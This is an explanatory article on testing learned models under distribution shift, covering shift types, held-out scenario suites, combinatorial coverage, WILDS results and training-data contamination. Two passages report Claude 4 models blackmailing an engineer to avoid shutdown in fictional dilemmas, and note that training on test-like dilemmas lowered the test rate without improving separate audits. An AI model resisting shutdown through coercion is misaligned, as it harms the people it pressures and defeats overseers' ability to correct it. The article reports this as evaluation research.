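# Robustness testing of learned models under distribution shift with held-out scenario suites

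## Why performance on familiar data is not enough

Robustness testing under distribution shift checks how a learned model behaves when conditions differ from those in its training data. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, pedestrian detectors in cars, and language models that answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer are all learned models. Any of them can do very well in the laboratory and then fail at a new hospital, in fog, or on requests unlike those in the training data. Robustness testing is meant to find such failures before release.

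### What an ordinary test measures

Developers usually split one collection of data at random, train the model on the larger part and score it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick that machine learning depends on. It works for its purpose, because a model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on the rest. But both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of situations, each with the same frequency, so the score estimates performance only on that distribution.

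*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, illustrates the problem with an invented study. Researchers pick 200 residents of the town of Princeton at random, fit a formula that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories on 160 of them, and test it on the other 40. The average squared error is 100 on both groups, so a typical prediction is off by about ten pounds. The test gives some confidence that the error would be similar across all 31,000 residents, though, as with an opinion poll, there is a small risk of an unlucky sample. It gives no confidence about people in Timbuktu and little about residents over seven feet tall, who are so few that their average squared error could be 500 without visibly changing the town's average. And if gaining weight became fashionable, so that everyone ate more and exercised less, the formula might fail even for the people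 in the original sample.

Test data from the same distribution as the training data is *familiar data*, which technical papers call "in-distribution". Test data from a different distribution is *shifted data*, or "out-of-distribution". Collecting more familiar data gives a more precise estimate of the model's performance on familiar data, but it doesn't measure performance on shifted data.

Relying on performance on familiar data can be an expensive mistake. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used samples from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and testing it on a random split of the samples would have confirmed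 the result. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and physical activity, none of which helps distinguish sick older men from healthy ones.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for what the model receives (an image, a list of symptoms, a request) and y for the correct answer. P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which

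P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y),

where "test" stands for whatever the model meets after training, including its actual use. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways, P(y|x)P(x) and P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) means the probability of answer y given input x. The three standard cases differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the input distribution P(x) changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs to tell cats from dogs and then tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

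*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the usual example, because diseases cause symptoms, and a disease can become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten patients with the symptom are ill. In a general practice where one patient in a hundred has the disease, only one in twelve patients with the symptom is ill. A model that learned in the clinic to raise an alarm at the symptom would raise mostly false alarms in the general practice.

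In *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), changes while, in the standard definition, P(x) stays the same. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so an order for a "coke" can mean one brand in one region and any fizzy drink in another. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, ranks concept shift as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, since P(y|x) is exactly what a model tries to learn from labelled examples. It is also the hardest to notice. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the pictures would look the same as before, so a tester needs new correct answers as well as new inputs.

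(The clinic example shows why the definitions need care. P(y|x) changed there too, from nine in ten to one in twelve, although nothing about the disease had altered. What makes it label shift is that P(x|y) stayed put.)

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another, including one that requires P(y|x) to change. They also set aside cases in which both factors change at once, which they judged rarer than the others and, in 2012, impossible to solve. That exclusion now looks too convenient, since a model moved to a new hospital may well encounter different scanners and a different mix of diseases together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a form of shift that combines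 them.

Inputs that never occurred in training pose a deeper difficulty. A standard result bounds a model's error on the new distribution by the sum of its error on the old one, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the disagreement between the old and new labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this disagreement has no definite value if the new inputs lie outside the training distribution. If training contained no night images, for example, P_train(y|x) for a night image can be anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has changed. They instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the answers across each pair. The resulting bound can be estimated from data, but this requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and a tester who has those can also score the model on them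 directly, which is the natural first step in release testing.

### A detector by day and by night

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give as an example of covariate shift a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Put invented numbers to it. A pedestrian detector is right 98% of the time by day and 80% at night. If a fraction n of the test data comes from the night, its overall score in per cent is

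98(1 − n) + 80n = 98 − 18n.

The detector scores 97.1% on a test set with 5% night images, but it would score 89% for a delivery firm that drives half its routes after dark. Only the mix of conditions differs between the two figures. A reader could not infer the detector's 80% accuracy on night images from the 97.1% score, because night images account for only 10 of the 29 errors per 1,000 test images. For the delivery firm, they would account for 100 of the 110 errors per 1,000 images.

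Reporting results by subgroup is more informative than reporting only the average, because readers can calculate the average for any mix from the two scores but can't recover the scores from the average alone. *Your ML model passed every test* (Pandey, 2026) recommends subgroup reporting in a checklist for teams about to release a model. However, a subgroup score may not apply to every case in the subgroup. If the night images all came from lit city streets, 80% may be far too optimistic for a country road.

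A good average can hide a complete lack of benefit in the conditions where people most need it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found an example on real roads when it compared vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the rate of pedestrian crashes was 27% lower overall for vehicles with the system, but no different at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Crash rates reflect the whole braking system, so they cannot show whether the training data, the sensors or the headlights were at fault.

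### What "held out" can mean

Engineers call test data "held out" in at least three senses, and a good deal of false confidence comes from mixing them up.

The weakest sense is *unseen examples*. The model did not train on these particular images or questions, but it trained on others from the same distribution. This is the random split again, and it tests for memorisation. (Even this much can fail through contamination, when test items or close copies of them reach the training data.)

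Testing on *unseen conditions* is more demanding. Developers leave a whole hospital, camera or season out of training and then test the model on it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test datasets, distinguishes these new domains from changes in the proportions of domains the model was trained on, such as a rise in the share of night driving.

In the remaining sense, a suite is held out from *development* if the developers have not used it to guide their decisions. A team that scores every version on the same scenarios and keeps the best one is using those scenarios to build the model, even if none of them ever enters the training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore calls for three datasets: development data to build the model, internal test data for the developers to check it, and verification data,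 used only once the developers think the model is fit for release. Information about the verification data is hidden from the developers because, if they knew of a failing case, they could always add it to the training set and find a model that gets it right without fixing the wider class of failures it belongs to. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes another defence, in which analysts access the test data only through an algorithm that limits how much its answers can reveal about any single example.

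Anthropic found that its Claude 4 language models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to a shift in conditions. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas they acted as agents with software tools. The team then trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas similar to the test. Its rate of bad behaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. Yet training of this kind did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Although the model had not seen the test dilemmas, they were no longer a fair sample of how it behaves elsewhere.

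A suite used for a release decision needs conditions that differ from training, in kind or in proportion, and developers must not have used it to guide their work. Data from a new hospital meets the first requirement, but it loses its value as an independent check if the team consults it every week. A random sample of the training collection, kept secret from developers, meets only the second because it is still familiar data.

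### Natural shift and crafted inputs

*Natural* shifts are changes in a model's inputs that nobody makes in order to fool it, such as nightfall, bad weather, worn sensors and new kinds of user. The AMLAS guidance covers these shifts when it defines robustness as performing well on inputs that are different from the training data but similar to it, and it gives flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. By contrast, a spammer who studies a filter and then writes messages unlike any in its training data is searching for inputs on which the model fails.

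The difference between natural shift and deliberate attack affects how a score should be interpreted. A natural condition has some frequency, known or not, so an average over scenarios can estimate how often the model will fail. An attacker who finds one failure can repeat it at will, and the average is then of little use. Held-out suites mainly test natural shift, while security testers use other methods to look for crafted inputs. Some cases fall between the two. In the textbook's example, a lender uses a model that has learned that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than people in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, applicants buy Oxfords, which makes the model's predictions wrong even though few applicants would consider this an attack.

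### Scenarios, suites and release gates

A *scenario* is one test situation, made up of starting conditions, any events that follow, and a rule for judging the outcome. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that crossed the road, and varied its clothing and the road lighting. Each combination of clothing and lighting becomes a scenario once it has a rule, such as that the car must stop before contact. For an image classifier, a scenario may be just a picture and its correct label. For a language model that works as an agent, a scenario may be a mailbox, some tools, a goal, an awkward message that arrives halfway through, and a list of actions that count as failure.

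A *suite* is a set of scenarios that together cover the changes of interest. Its limits come from the *operating range*, the written statement of the conditions in which the system is meant to work (called the "operational design domain" in driving). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market. Its operating range excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European signs, which the model may not have learned from the few training images that show them. Most of the useful scenarios are like these rare signs, within the operating range but not well covered by the training data.

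A *release gate* is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which results allow, restrict or block a release. For the detector above, a gate might require 95% in every lighting condition but permit a daytime-only release if night is the only failure. The detector would then be released only for daytime use. A gate based only on the average would have approved it for all hours, because its average was 97.1%.

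In order, the whole task runs as follows.

1. Write down the operating range and the changes to expect within it.
2. Build scenarios for those changes, from recorded data, by altering existing data, or in simulation.
3. Keep the suite away from the people who develop the model.
4. Choose the measures and the number of scenarios, and fix the gate before anyone sees a result.
5. Have independent testers run the model on the suite and on matched familiar data, and break the results down by condition.
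6. Trace the failures to their causes and report them.
7. Apply the gate. A model that fails goes back for more data or for revised requirements, and will later need scenarios from which its developers have not already learned.
8. After release, monitor whether the conditions of use still match those that the suite covered.

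## Deciding which changes a suite must cover

Testers can find a failure only under conditions they thought to include, so they have to choose the conditions before they build scenarios. In an invented example, a clinic wants to use a language model as an appointment assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up free times in a calendar and books appointments. The developer tested it on 2,000 old messages from a clinic in another city, and it did well. The new clinic can work out in five steps what else to test.

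1. Write down the operating range. Here it might be adult patients, messages in English or Spanish, routine appointments and one calendar system, with anything urgent going to a nurse.
2. Go through the range and list the ways in which use can differ from the training data.
3. Rank the differences by how often they will occur and how much harm a failure would do.
4. Choose levels for each difference, such as one, three or five spelling mistakes per message.
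5. Record what the suite leaves out, and why.

Nobody can test everything, so testers have to rank the changes. Applied Intuition's *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road AVs* recommends setting priorities by frequency and severity, and reports that Hussein Mehanna of the robotaxi company Cruise called full coverage impractical at a workshop on driverless cars. Suppose that of every 10,000 messages to the clinic, 2,000 contain spelling mistakes, 20 arrive while the calendar is down, and 5 mention chest pain in passing. The testers score the harm of a failure at 1 for a needless follow-up question, 50 for a patient who turns up without an appointment, and 10,000 for a missed heart attack. Multiplying frequency by harm gives 2,000 for spelling, 1,000 for the calendar and 50,000 for chest pain, which would have come last on frequency alone. The product is a reasonable way to order the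 list, but a severe item shouldn't be dropped just because its product is low, since the harm scores are judgements and the frequencies of rare events are often guesses.

Defining levels of severity for a change makes tests of it repeatable. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a tool that applies changes such as blur or brightness to test data at six levels, where level 0 means no change. For text, the level is the number of edits to a sentence. A person should still be able to give the right answer at the highest level, because misclassifying a photograph that nobody could recognize is not a fault in the model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first divide continuous quantities, such as rainfall, into a finite set of values. The suite will miss any failure that occurs only between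 two of those values. It makes sense to put one level at the edge of the operating range, since that is the worst case the system is supposed to handle.

The record of omissions matters because leaving out even dull cases can distort a result. In the *GenBench* (2023) workshop proceedings, Saini and colleagues examined nine models that extract facts from news sentences, such as who founded which company. The usual tests had left out sentences containing no such fact. When the researchers put them back, the models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and invented facts, fell by about 10–15% on one dataset and 6–14% on another.

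### Writing the operating range

The most detailed format for this is the driving standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which divides the operating conditions of an automated driving system into three groups. *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, such as road types, junctions, surfaces and traffic lights. *Environmental conditions* include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each group has finer attributes, and developers state which values they include, exclude or allow only under some condition. An entry might read "motorways only; rain up to 10 mm an hour; no snow; at night only where the road is lit". Numbers are preferable to words like "heavy", which a manufacturer and a city council may understand differently.

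The standard distinguishes the operating range from the *target operational domain*, the conditions the system will meet where it runs. If a city gets snow and the car's range excludes snow, the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when snow begins. ISO therefore calls for scenarios inside the range, at its boundary and outside it, and for comparing the whole scenario set with the range to find gaps.

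Two newer documents help with the practical work. PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, used to be a separate specification. The current edition, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is guidance on applying ISO 34503, with more examples. The industry association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a format for writing operating ranges in files that both people and programs can read.

Language-model agents need the same kind of statement, but with conditions other than weather and junctions. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether agents keep to their job, each agent has a profile with its main role, the requests it should handle and the requests it must refuse. These profiles cover topics but include little about the conditions of use. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) has separate terms for the assumed conditions of use ("operating environment") and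 the behaviour that is acceptable under them ("operational envelope"). For the appointment assistant, the conditions would include who can write to it, in which languages, with which tools and for how long. Broad labels are not specific enough. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) cites two studies that are both presented as tests of generalisation in the "household" domain, though one tests handling objects and the other tests navigating a home.

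### Ten kinds of change

*Degraded inputs* are the easiest to test, because testers can degrade data they already have. Arif and colleagues tested a traffic sign classifier on images altered by darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure. At the clinic, the equivalent would be spelling mistakes or a message dictated in a noisy street.

*New places or institutions* bring many small differences at once. In a WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs, the test pictures come from cameras that supplied no training pictures, each with its own background and angle. Another WILDS dataset covers the *passage of time*, with satellite images from before 2013 for training and later ones for testing. A clinic would see the first kind of change if it opened a branch with different appointment types, and the second if patients began asking about a vaccine that did not exist when the model was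 trained.

*Under-represented groups* turn up every day but make up little of the training data. Spanish speakers are one example if only one training message in a hundred was in Spanish. *Rare events* hardly ever happen, such as a lorry lying across a motorway or a patient describing the signs of a stroke while asking for a dental check-up. A tester can usually find more people from an under-represented group, but often has to stage rare events.

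*New combinations of familiar parts* are harder to spot, since every part looks ordinary. Madras and Zemel, in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, searched a large photograph collection for them. They chose a recorded property of each example, wrote a rule for which values count as unusual, and kept only the test examples that satisfied the rule. One rule looked for objects without their usual companions, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside with no sky in view. It also found the opposite case, such as a laid dining table with no bowl on it, used to test a model that detects bowls. A second rule compared captions to find scenes that were unusual as a whole, and it selected different pictures. For nearly all of the 171 kinds of object and background tested, models did worse on the unusual examples under either rule. But the choice of rule could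 change which training methods appeared to work best, so a claim that a model is "robust to unusual contexts" means little unless it states the rule.

The remaining four kinds matter most for systems that act over time. *Unfamiliar people or agents* might include another company's booking program, which requests thirty slots from the clinic and responds within a second. *Failing tools or sensors* are most dangerous when they fail without an error message, as when the calendar returns yesterday's data.

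*Longer tasks* give small errors more chances to occur. If the assistant gets each booking right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a five-booking task without a mistake 95% of the time and a sixty-booking task only 55% of the time. This drop occurs even without distribution shift. A length test should therefore score individual steps as well as the final outcome, to show whether the 99% itself falls as the task goes on.

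*Conflicting goals or pressure* would arise if a manager told the assistant to fill every slot by noon while the clinic's rules reserve two for emergencies. The fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail are also examples.

### Covering combinations

A driving model may handle rain, darkness and cyclists separately, yet miss a cyclist on a rainy night. If testers choose four weather conditions, three light levels, five road types and six kinds of road user, there are 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 combinations. A few more factors would raise the number into the millions.

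*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations of a given size that appear in the suite. *Pairwise* coverage requires every pair of values to appear together at least once, such as rain with night, rain with cyclist, or night with roundabout. The example has 119 such pairs. A suite needs at least 30 scenarios to cover them, because five road types and six kinds of road user make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of those 30.

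Thirty scenarios are also enough. If the values of each factor are numbered from zero, the suite can have one scenario for each pairing of road type r with road user u. That scenario uses weather number (r + u) mod 4 and light level number (r + 2u) mod 3, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Together, these scenarios cover all 119 pairs.

| Values taken together | Combinations | Fewest scenarios that could cover them all | Combinations covered by the 30 scenarios |
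|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 119 | 30 | 119 |
| Three | 342 | at least 120 | 120 |
| Four | 360 | 360 | 30 |

The last column shows the coverage lost by running fewer tests. If roundabouts are road type 2, cyclists are road user 1, snow is weather 3 and dusk is light level 1, the suite tests cyclists at roundabouts exactly once, in snow at dusk. A system that missed them only in rain would pass. The share of combinations left untested grows with the number of factors. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, consider a control system with 20 sensors that can each take 10 values, which gives 10²⁰ possible combinations. About 180 tests cover every pair of values, but they are unlikely to catch a fault that occurs only when several sensors have unusual values at once.

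The number of factors a suite must combine depends on how many a typical failure involves. In studies from 1999 to 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that nearly all involved at most six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that covering all four-way to six-way combinations can give very strong assurance. A suite that covers only every pair of factors could still miss the combination behind a fatal crash that NIST's *Autonomous Systems* traces to four factors together: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car, which was driving in autonomous mode.

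There is some evidence that the approach carries over to driving. NIST cites experiments by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering three-way combinations revealed every type of fault they were looking for, while random testing and automated search sometimes missed some. However, a fault in ordinary software usually appears whenever its triggering condition holds, whereas an image model may recognise one cyclist in the rain and miss the next. One success therefore doesn't show that the model handles a combination reliably, so each of the 30 scenarios needs several examples.

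Some combinations are impossible, such as snow at 30 °C. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines a valid suite as one that respects the constraints ruling these out, and lists programs that can generate suites, including ACTS and PICT. Testers should exclude only impossible combinations, because improbable ones are often what they are looking for.

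Testers who can't afford three-way tests can estimate some results from simpler ones. If a model is right on 90% of blurred images and 80% of dim ones, and the two effects are independent, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images that are both. A measured score well below 72% means the effects make each other worse. Arif and colleagues automated a more flexible version of this idea. Three changes at six levels each give 216 tests, and their tool runs only those with at most two changes and predicts the other 125. Across five image and language tasks, its error in estimating overall robustness was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer model runs. The largest error, about 11 percentage points, came where all three changes were severe. Safety testers most need accurate results in those conditions, so it is better to run real tests there and use predictions for milder cases.

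Testers can also use combinations to help decide what to test first. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares the combinations in two datasets to predict how a model trained on one will perform on the other. A tester with access to the training data can compare it with the operating range in the same way and start with the combinations that the training data lacks.

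### What counts as shifted when the training data is secret

We have assumed so far that testers know roughly what data the model was trained on. For most leading language models, nobody outside the developer knows this, and the data is so broad that a scenario that seems exotic to testers may be common in it.

This problem appeared earlier with image models. Researchers used to train models on photographs and test them on sketches and paintings, which were clearly shifted data. Models such as CLIP then learned from hundreds of millions of web images, including sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) restored the original test by cutting a web dataset down to natural photographs and training CLIP on those alone. The resulting models still had difficulty with sketches and paintings, and the researchers concluded that web-scale training had created only an illusion of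 generalisation. Someone releasing the full CLIP model can treat its good performance on sketches as real, but not as evidence that the model will handle a style it has never seen.

When a model's training data is undisclosed, testers have three main methods, but whichever they use, they tend to answer an easier question than the one they care about. For example, a new mathematics exercise is *unseen*, but hardly *shifted* if the model has trained on a million similar ones.

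A suite can use material that appeared after the model's training data ends. But *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the training cutoff often differs considerably from the release date, and that a model can have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that developers may also have had private access to material before it became public. Later models can train on any material once it is public. The safest choice is material about events after the model's release, provided that the developer has not updated the model since and the model cannot search the web.

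Some researchers treat a drop in scores after the cutoff as a sign that the older questions had leaked. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that this inference is unreliable. A language model wrote 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers after their cutoffs. When the team blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers instead, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. Both tests drew on the same collection of papers, so the absence of a drop doesn't show that a model never saw the material. This weakens the reassurance from *InteractBench* (2026), a programming test on which six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed no sudden drop by year of release.

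**Similarity search.** If the training data is open, testers can convert each test and training item into a list of numbers that represents its content, then find the training items most similar to each test item. This comes closest to measuring shift itself, but similarity is an imperfect guide to performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that CLIP did better on images with close matches in its training data, but retraining without those matches showed that they did not explain all of its success.

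Checking whether test items are unfamiliar to a model is even harder for text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of programming problems. They found at least one for every problem in the MBPP test and for 76% of those in CodeForces, although they sampled only 1% of the data from the main phase of training. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. For CodeForces, the nearest match was a duplicate only 28% of the time, so checking that match alone would have missed most of them. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of shift, although a close match is good evidence of familiarity once someone has read it.

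For a closed model, testers can run the search on an open one and hope the result holds for both. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, checks its items only against models with disclosed training data. This supports its claim for those models, but a closed model may have been trained on far more data.

Models usually haven't seen private data, such as a hospital's internal notes or a company's old emails, because it was never on the public web. But a paywall doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the text behind it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) reports signs that an OpenAI model recognised text from paywalled O'Reilly books. Even truly private emails may closely resemble public ones that a model has read.

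For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, then tested it on stories with errors added. Because they knew what was in the training data, they could show beyond reasonable doubt that the test stories were shifted. Nobody can do that with a commercial model, so testers should be cautious about calling a suite "out-of-distribution", which is a claim about the training data that an outsider can rarely support. They can state how the suite differs from the familiar data they compare it with, and give their evidence that the model has not seen the material. A finding such as "The score falls by 12 points when the calendar tool fails" is useful to the clinic whether or not the training data included some calendar failures.

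### Situations that nobody listed

One objection to this procedure is that the worst failures will come from something missing from the list. ISO acknowledges that, in practice, no operating range will cover everything the real world contains.

Combinatorial testing is a partial solution. If testers list colour, angle and light as factors, the method will produce the combination of a white truck at a particular angle against a bright sky without anyone having to imagine it. It cannot cover a factor missing from the list. Searching recorded data can help with missing factors, though it finds only scenes that someone has already photographed. Madras and Zemel's caption rule, for example, picked out odd scenes without anyone having to say in advance what was odd about them.

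The more practical reply is to test how the system responds to situations it doesn't understand. ISO 34503 calls for a fallback manoeuvre when a car leaves its operating range, and the clinic's assistant could pass the conversation to a receptionist. Testers can write strange cases, such as a message meant for a veterinary surgery or a calendar with eight-day weeks, and score whether the assistant hands the conversation over. Ten successes don't prove that it will recognise the next strange case, particularly if that one looks normal. But they are better evidence about unlisted situations than another hundred routine bookings, and a failure is a reason to keep a person watching the system after release.

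## Building scenarios from recorded data

Developers can usually build shifted scenarios most cheaply from a dataset they already own. They withhold the data from one hospital, country or camera, or from the latest year, during training and use it as the test. The inputs are real, and most are already labeled.

Suppose the developer of the clinic's appointment assistant has old messages from six clinics. It could train on four, use the fifth to choose between versions of the model, and save the sixth for the release test. It should also set aside some messages from the four training clinics, so that it has a score on familiar data to compare with. (Replaying old conversations to a language model brings problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

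The developer has to withhold the sixth clinic's data before training. If the developer later trains the final model on all six clinics, the sixth is no longer held out, and the earlier result is evidence about the training method rather than the final model. Someone who buys a finished model can't withhold data from its training. Withholding a hospital from the last stage of training also doesn't help much if an earlier stage included that hospital's images.

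### WILDS

WILDS, released in 2020, became the pattern for tests of this kind. Its ten datasets include wildlife photographs, tissue slides, molecules, wheat fields, satellite images, online comments and program code. Each example is labeled with its *domain*, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Some datasets test a model on new domains, while others test it on domains seen in training and use its score on the worst one. The satellite dataset does both, by testing on images from new years and using the score from the region of the world where the model does worst.

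The drops in performance were large. A model trained to detect tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from its training hospitals, but only 70.3% from a new hospital. For wildlife photographs, the macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 at new cameras. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model whose training data included some later images.

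The satellite comparison differs from the other two because both of its scores come from the same test images. Koh and colleagues prefer this design where there is enough data for it. Their example is a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Densely planted wheat is harder to count, so if North American fields are denser, a model trained in Europe might do badly there even if its training data had included North American wheat. To separate difficulty from shift, they replace part of the training data with examples from the new conditions, train a second model, and score both models on the same new images. For a release decision, the original model's score at the new site matters most, whatever its cause. The second model helps a team decide how to respond to a bad score, since it shows whether training on more data from such places would improve it.

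Koh and colleagues studied models that used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a suspect carried a weapon. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not reduce the disparities. The researchers attributed the disparities to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, and left the dataset out of their benchmark.

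WILDS leaves out datasets on which a real shift did little harm, such as product reviews from new categories, so it can't be used to estimate how often shifts lower performance. Its results do suggest that shifts can compound, since performance on the satellite data differed between regions only once the test images also came from later years.

In later work on the hospital data, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the original type of model and got 96.6% on familiar hospitals, against 78.7% and 67.3% at the two withheld ones. Newer models do far better. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted a simple classifier to each of eight foundation models (large models pretrained on many images) using patches from one hospital, then tested it on another. Across all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals, the models' mean AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 0.996. AUROC is the probability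 that a model scores a random tumour patch above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms at a new hospital if its threshold no longer fits.

According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of ten pathology models found that nine of them represented images in a way that allowed the hospital to be predicted with 93–99% accuracy. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers built on such models still often perform worse at a new hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training improved robustness across hospitals for every model tested. The best models now score near the maximum on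 the WILDS hospital test, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will perform at a new hospital.

### Placing scenarios on an axis

Many shifts are matters of degree, such as how crowded a street is, rather than changes between ready-made categories like hospitals. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for these. A *characterization function* c turns each scenario s into a description c(s), which may be a single number. A *splitting function* f then uses that description to put the scenario in the "seen" part, for training and validation, or the "unseen" part, for testing. A tester can change either function without changing the other.

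They applied the method to about 45,000 driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The task is to predict where a car will go next. They split the same scenarios along three axes.

- For *distractors*, c counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. The test set is the 15% of scenarios with the most distractors, with those distractors then deleted. Ideally the deletion would leave a model's predictions unchanged.
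- For *safety relevance*, c scores how much danger the car has to anticipate, and f withholds the top 15%.
- For *road layout*, c converts each map into a numerical description of its shape. The program then groups similar maps, and f withholds the groups that stand out most clearly from the rest.

The team tested four predictors: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR. A naive baseline used only the car's own past movement, with no map or other traffic. As a control, the team also trained and tested every model on a random split.

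The table shows the average change across the five models between seen validation scenarios and unseen test scenarios. Each model predicts six possible paths for the car. Final-position error is the distance from the end of the best predicted path to where the car ended up, and a miss means none of the six paths came close enough. A collision means a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path.

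| Test scenarios | Final-position error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Many distractors, deleted | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

To summarise such results, Navarro and colleagues compare each model with a reference. For an error measure m, the ratio on each part of the data is

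ρ = m(reference) / m(model),

so a value above 1 means that the model beats the reference. The score for one axis is the average, over five error measures, of

√(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen).

The result is called *quality* if the reference is the naive baseline on the same scenarios, and *stability* if the reference is the model's own result in the random-split control. In the distractor test, AutoBot's final-position error was 2.625 metres on seen scenarios and 3.344 on unseen ones, compared with 2.519 and 2.500 in the control. The ratios of control error to test error are 0.960 and 0.748, which combine to 0.85. Averaging over all five measures gives AutoBot a stability of 0.824.

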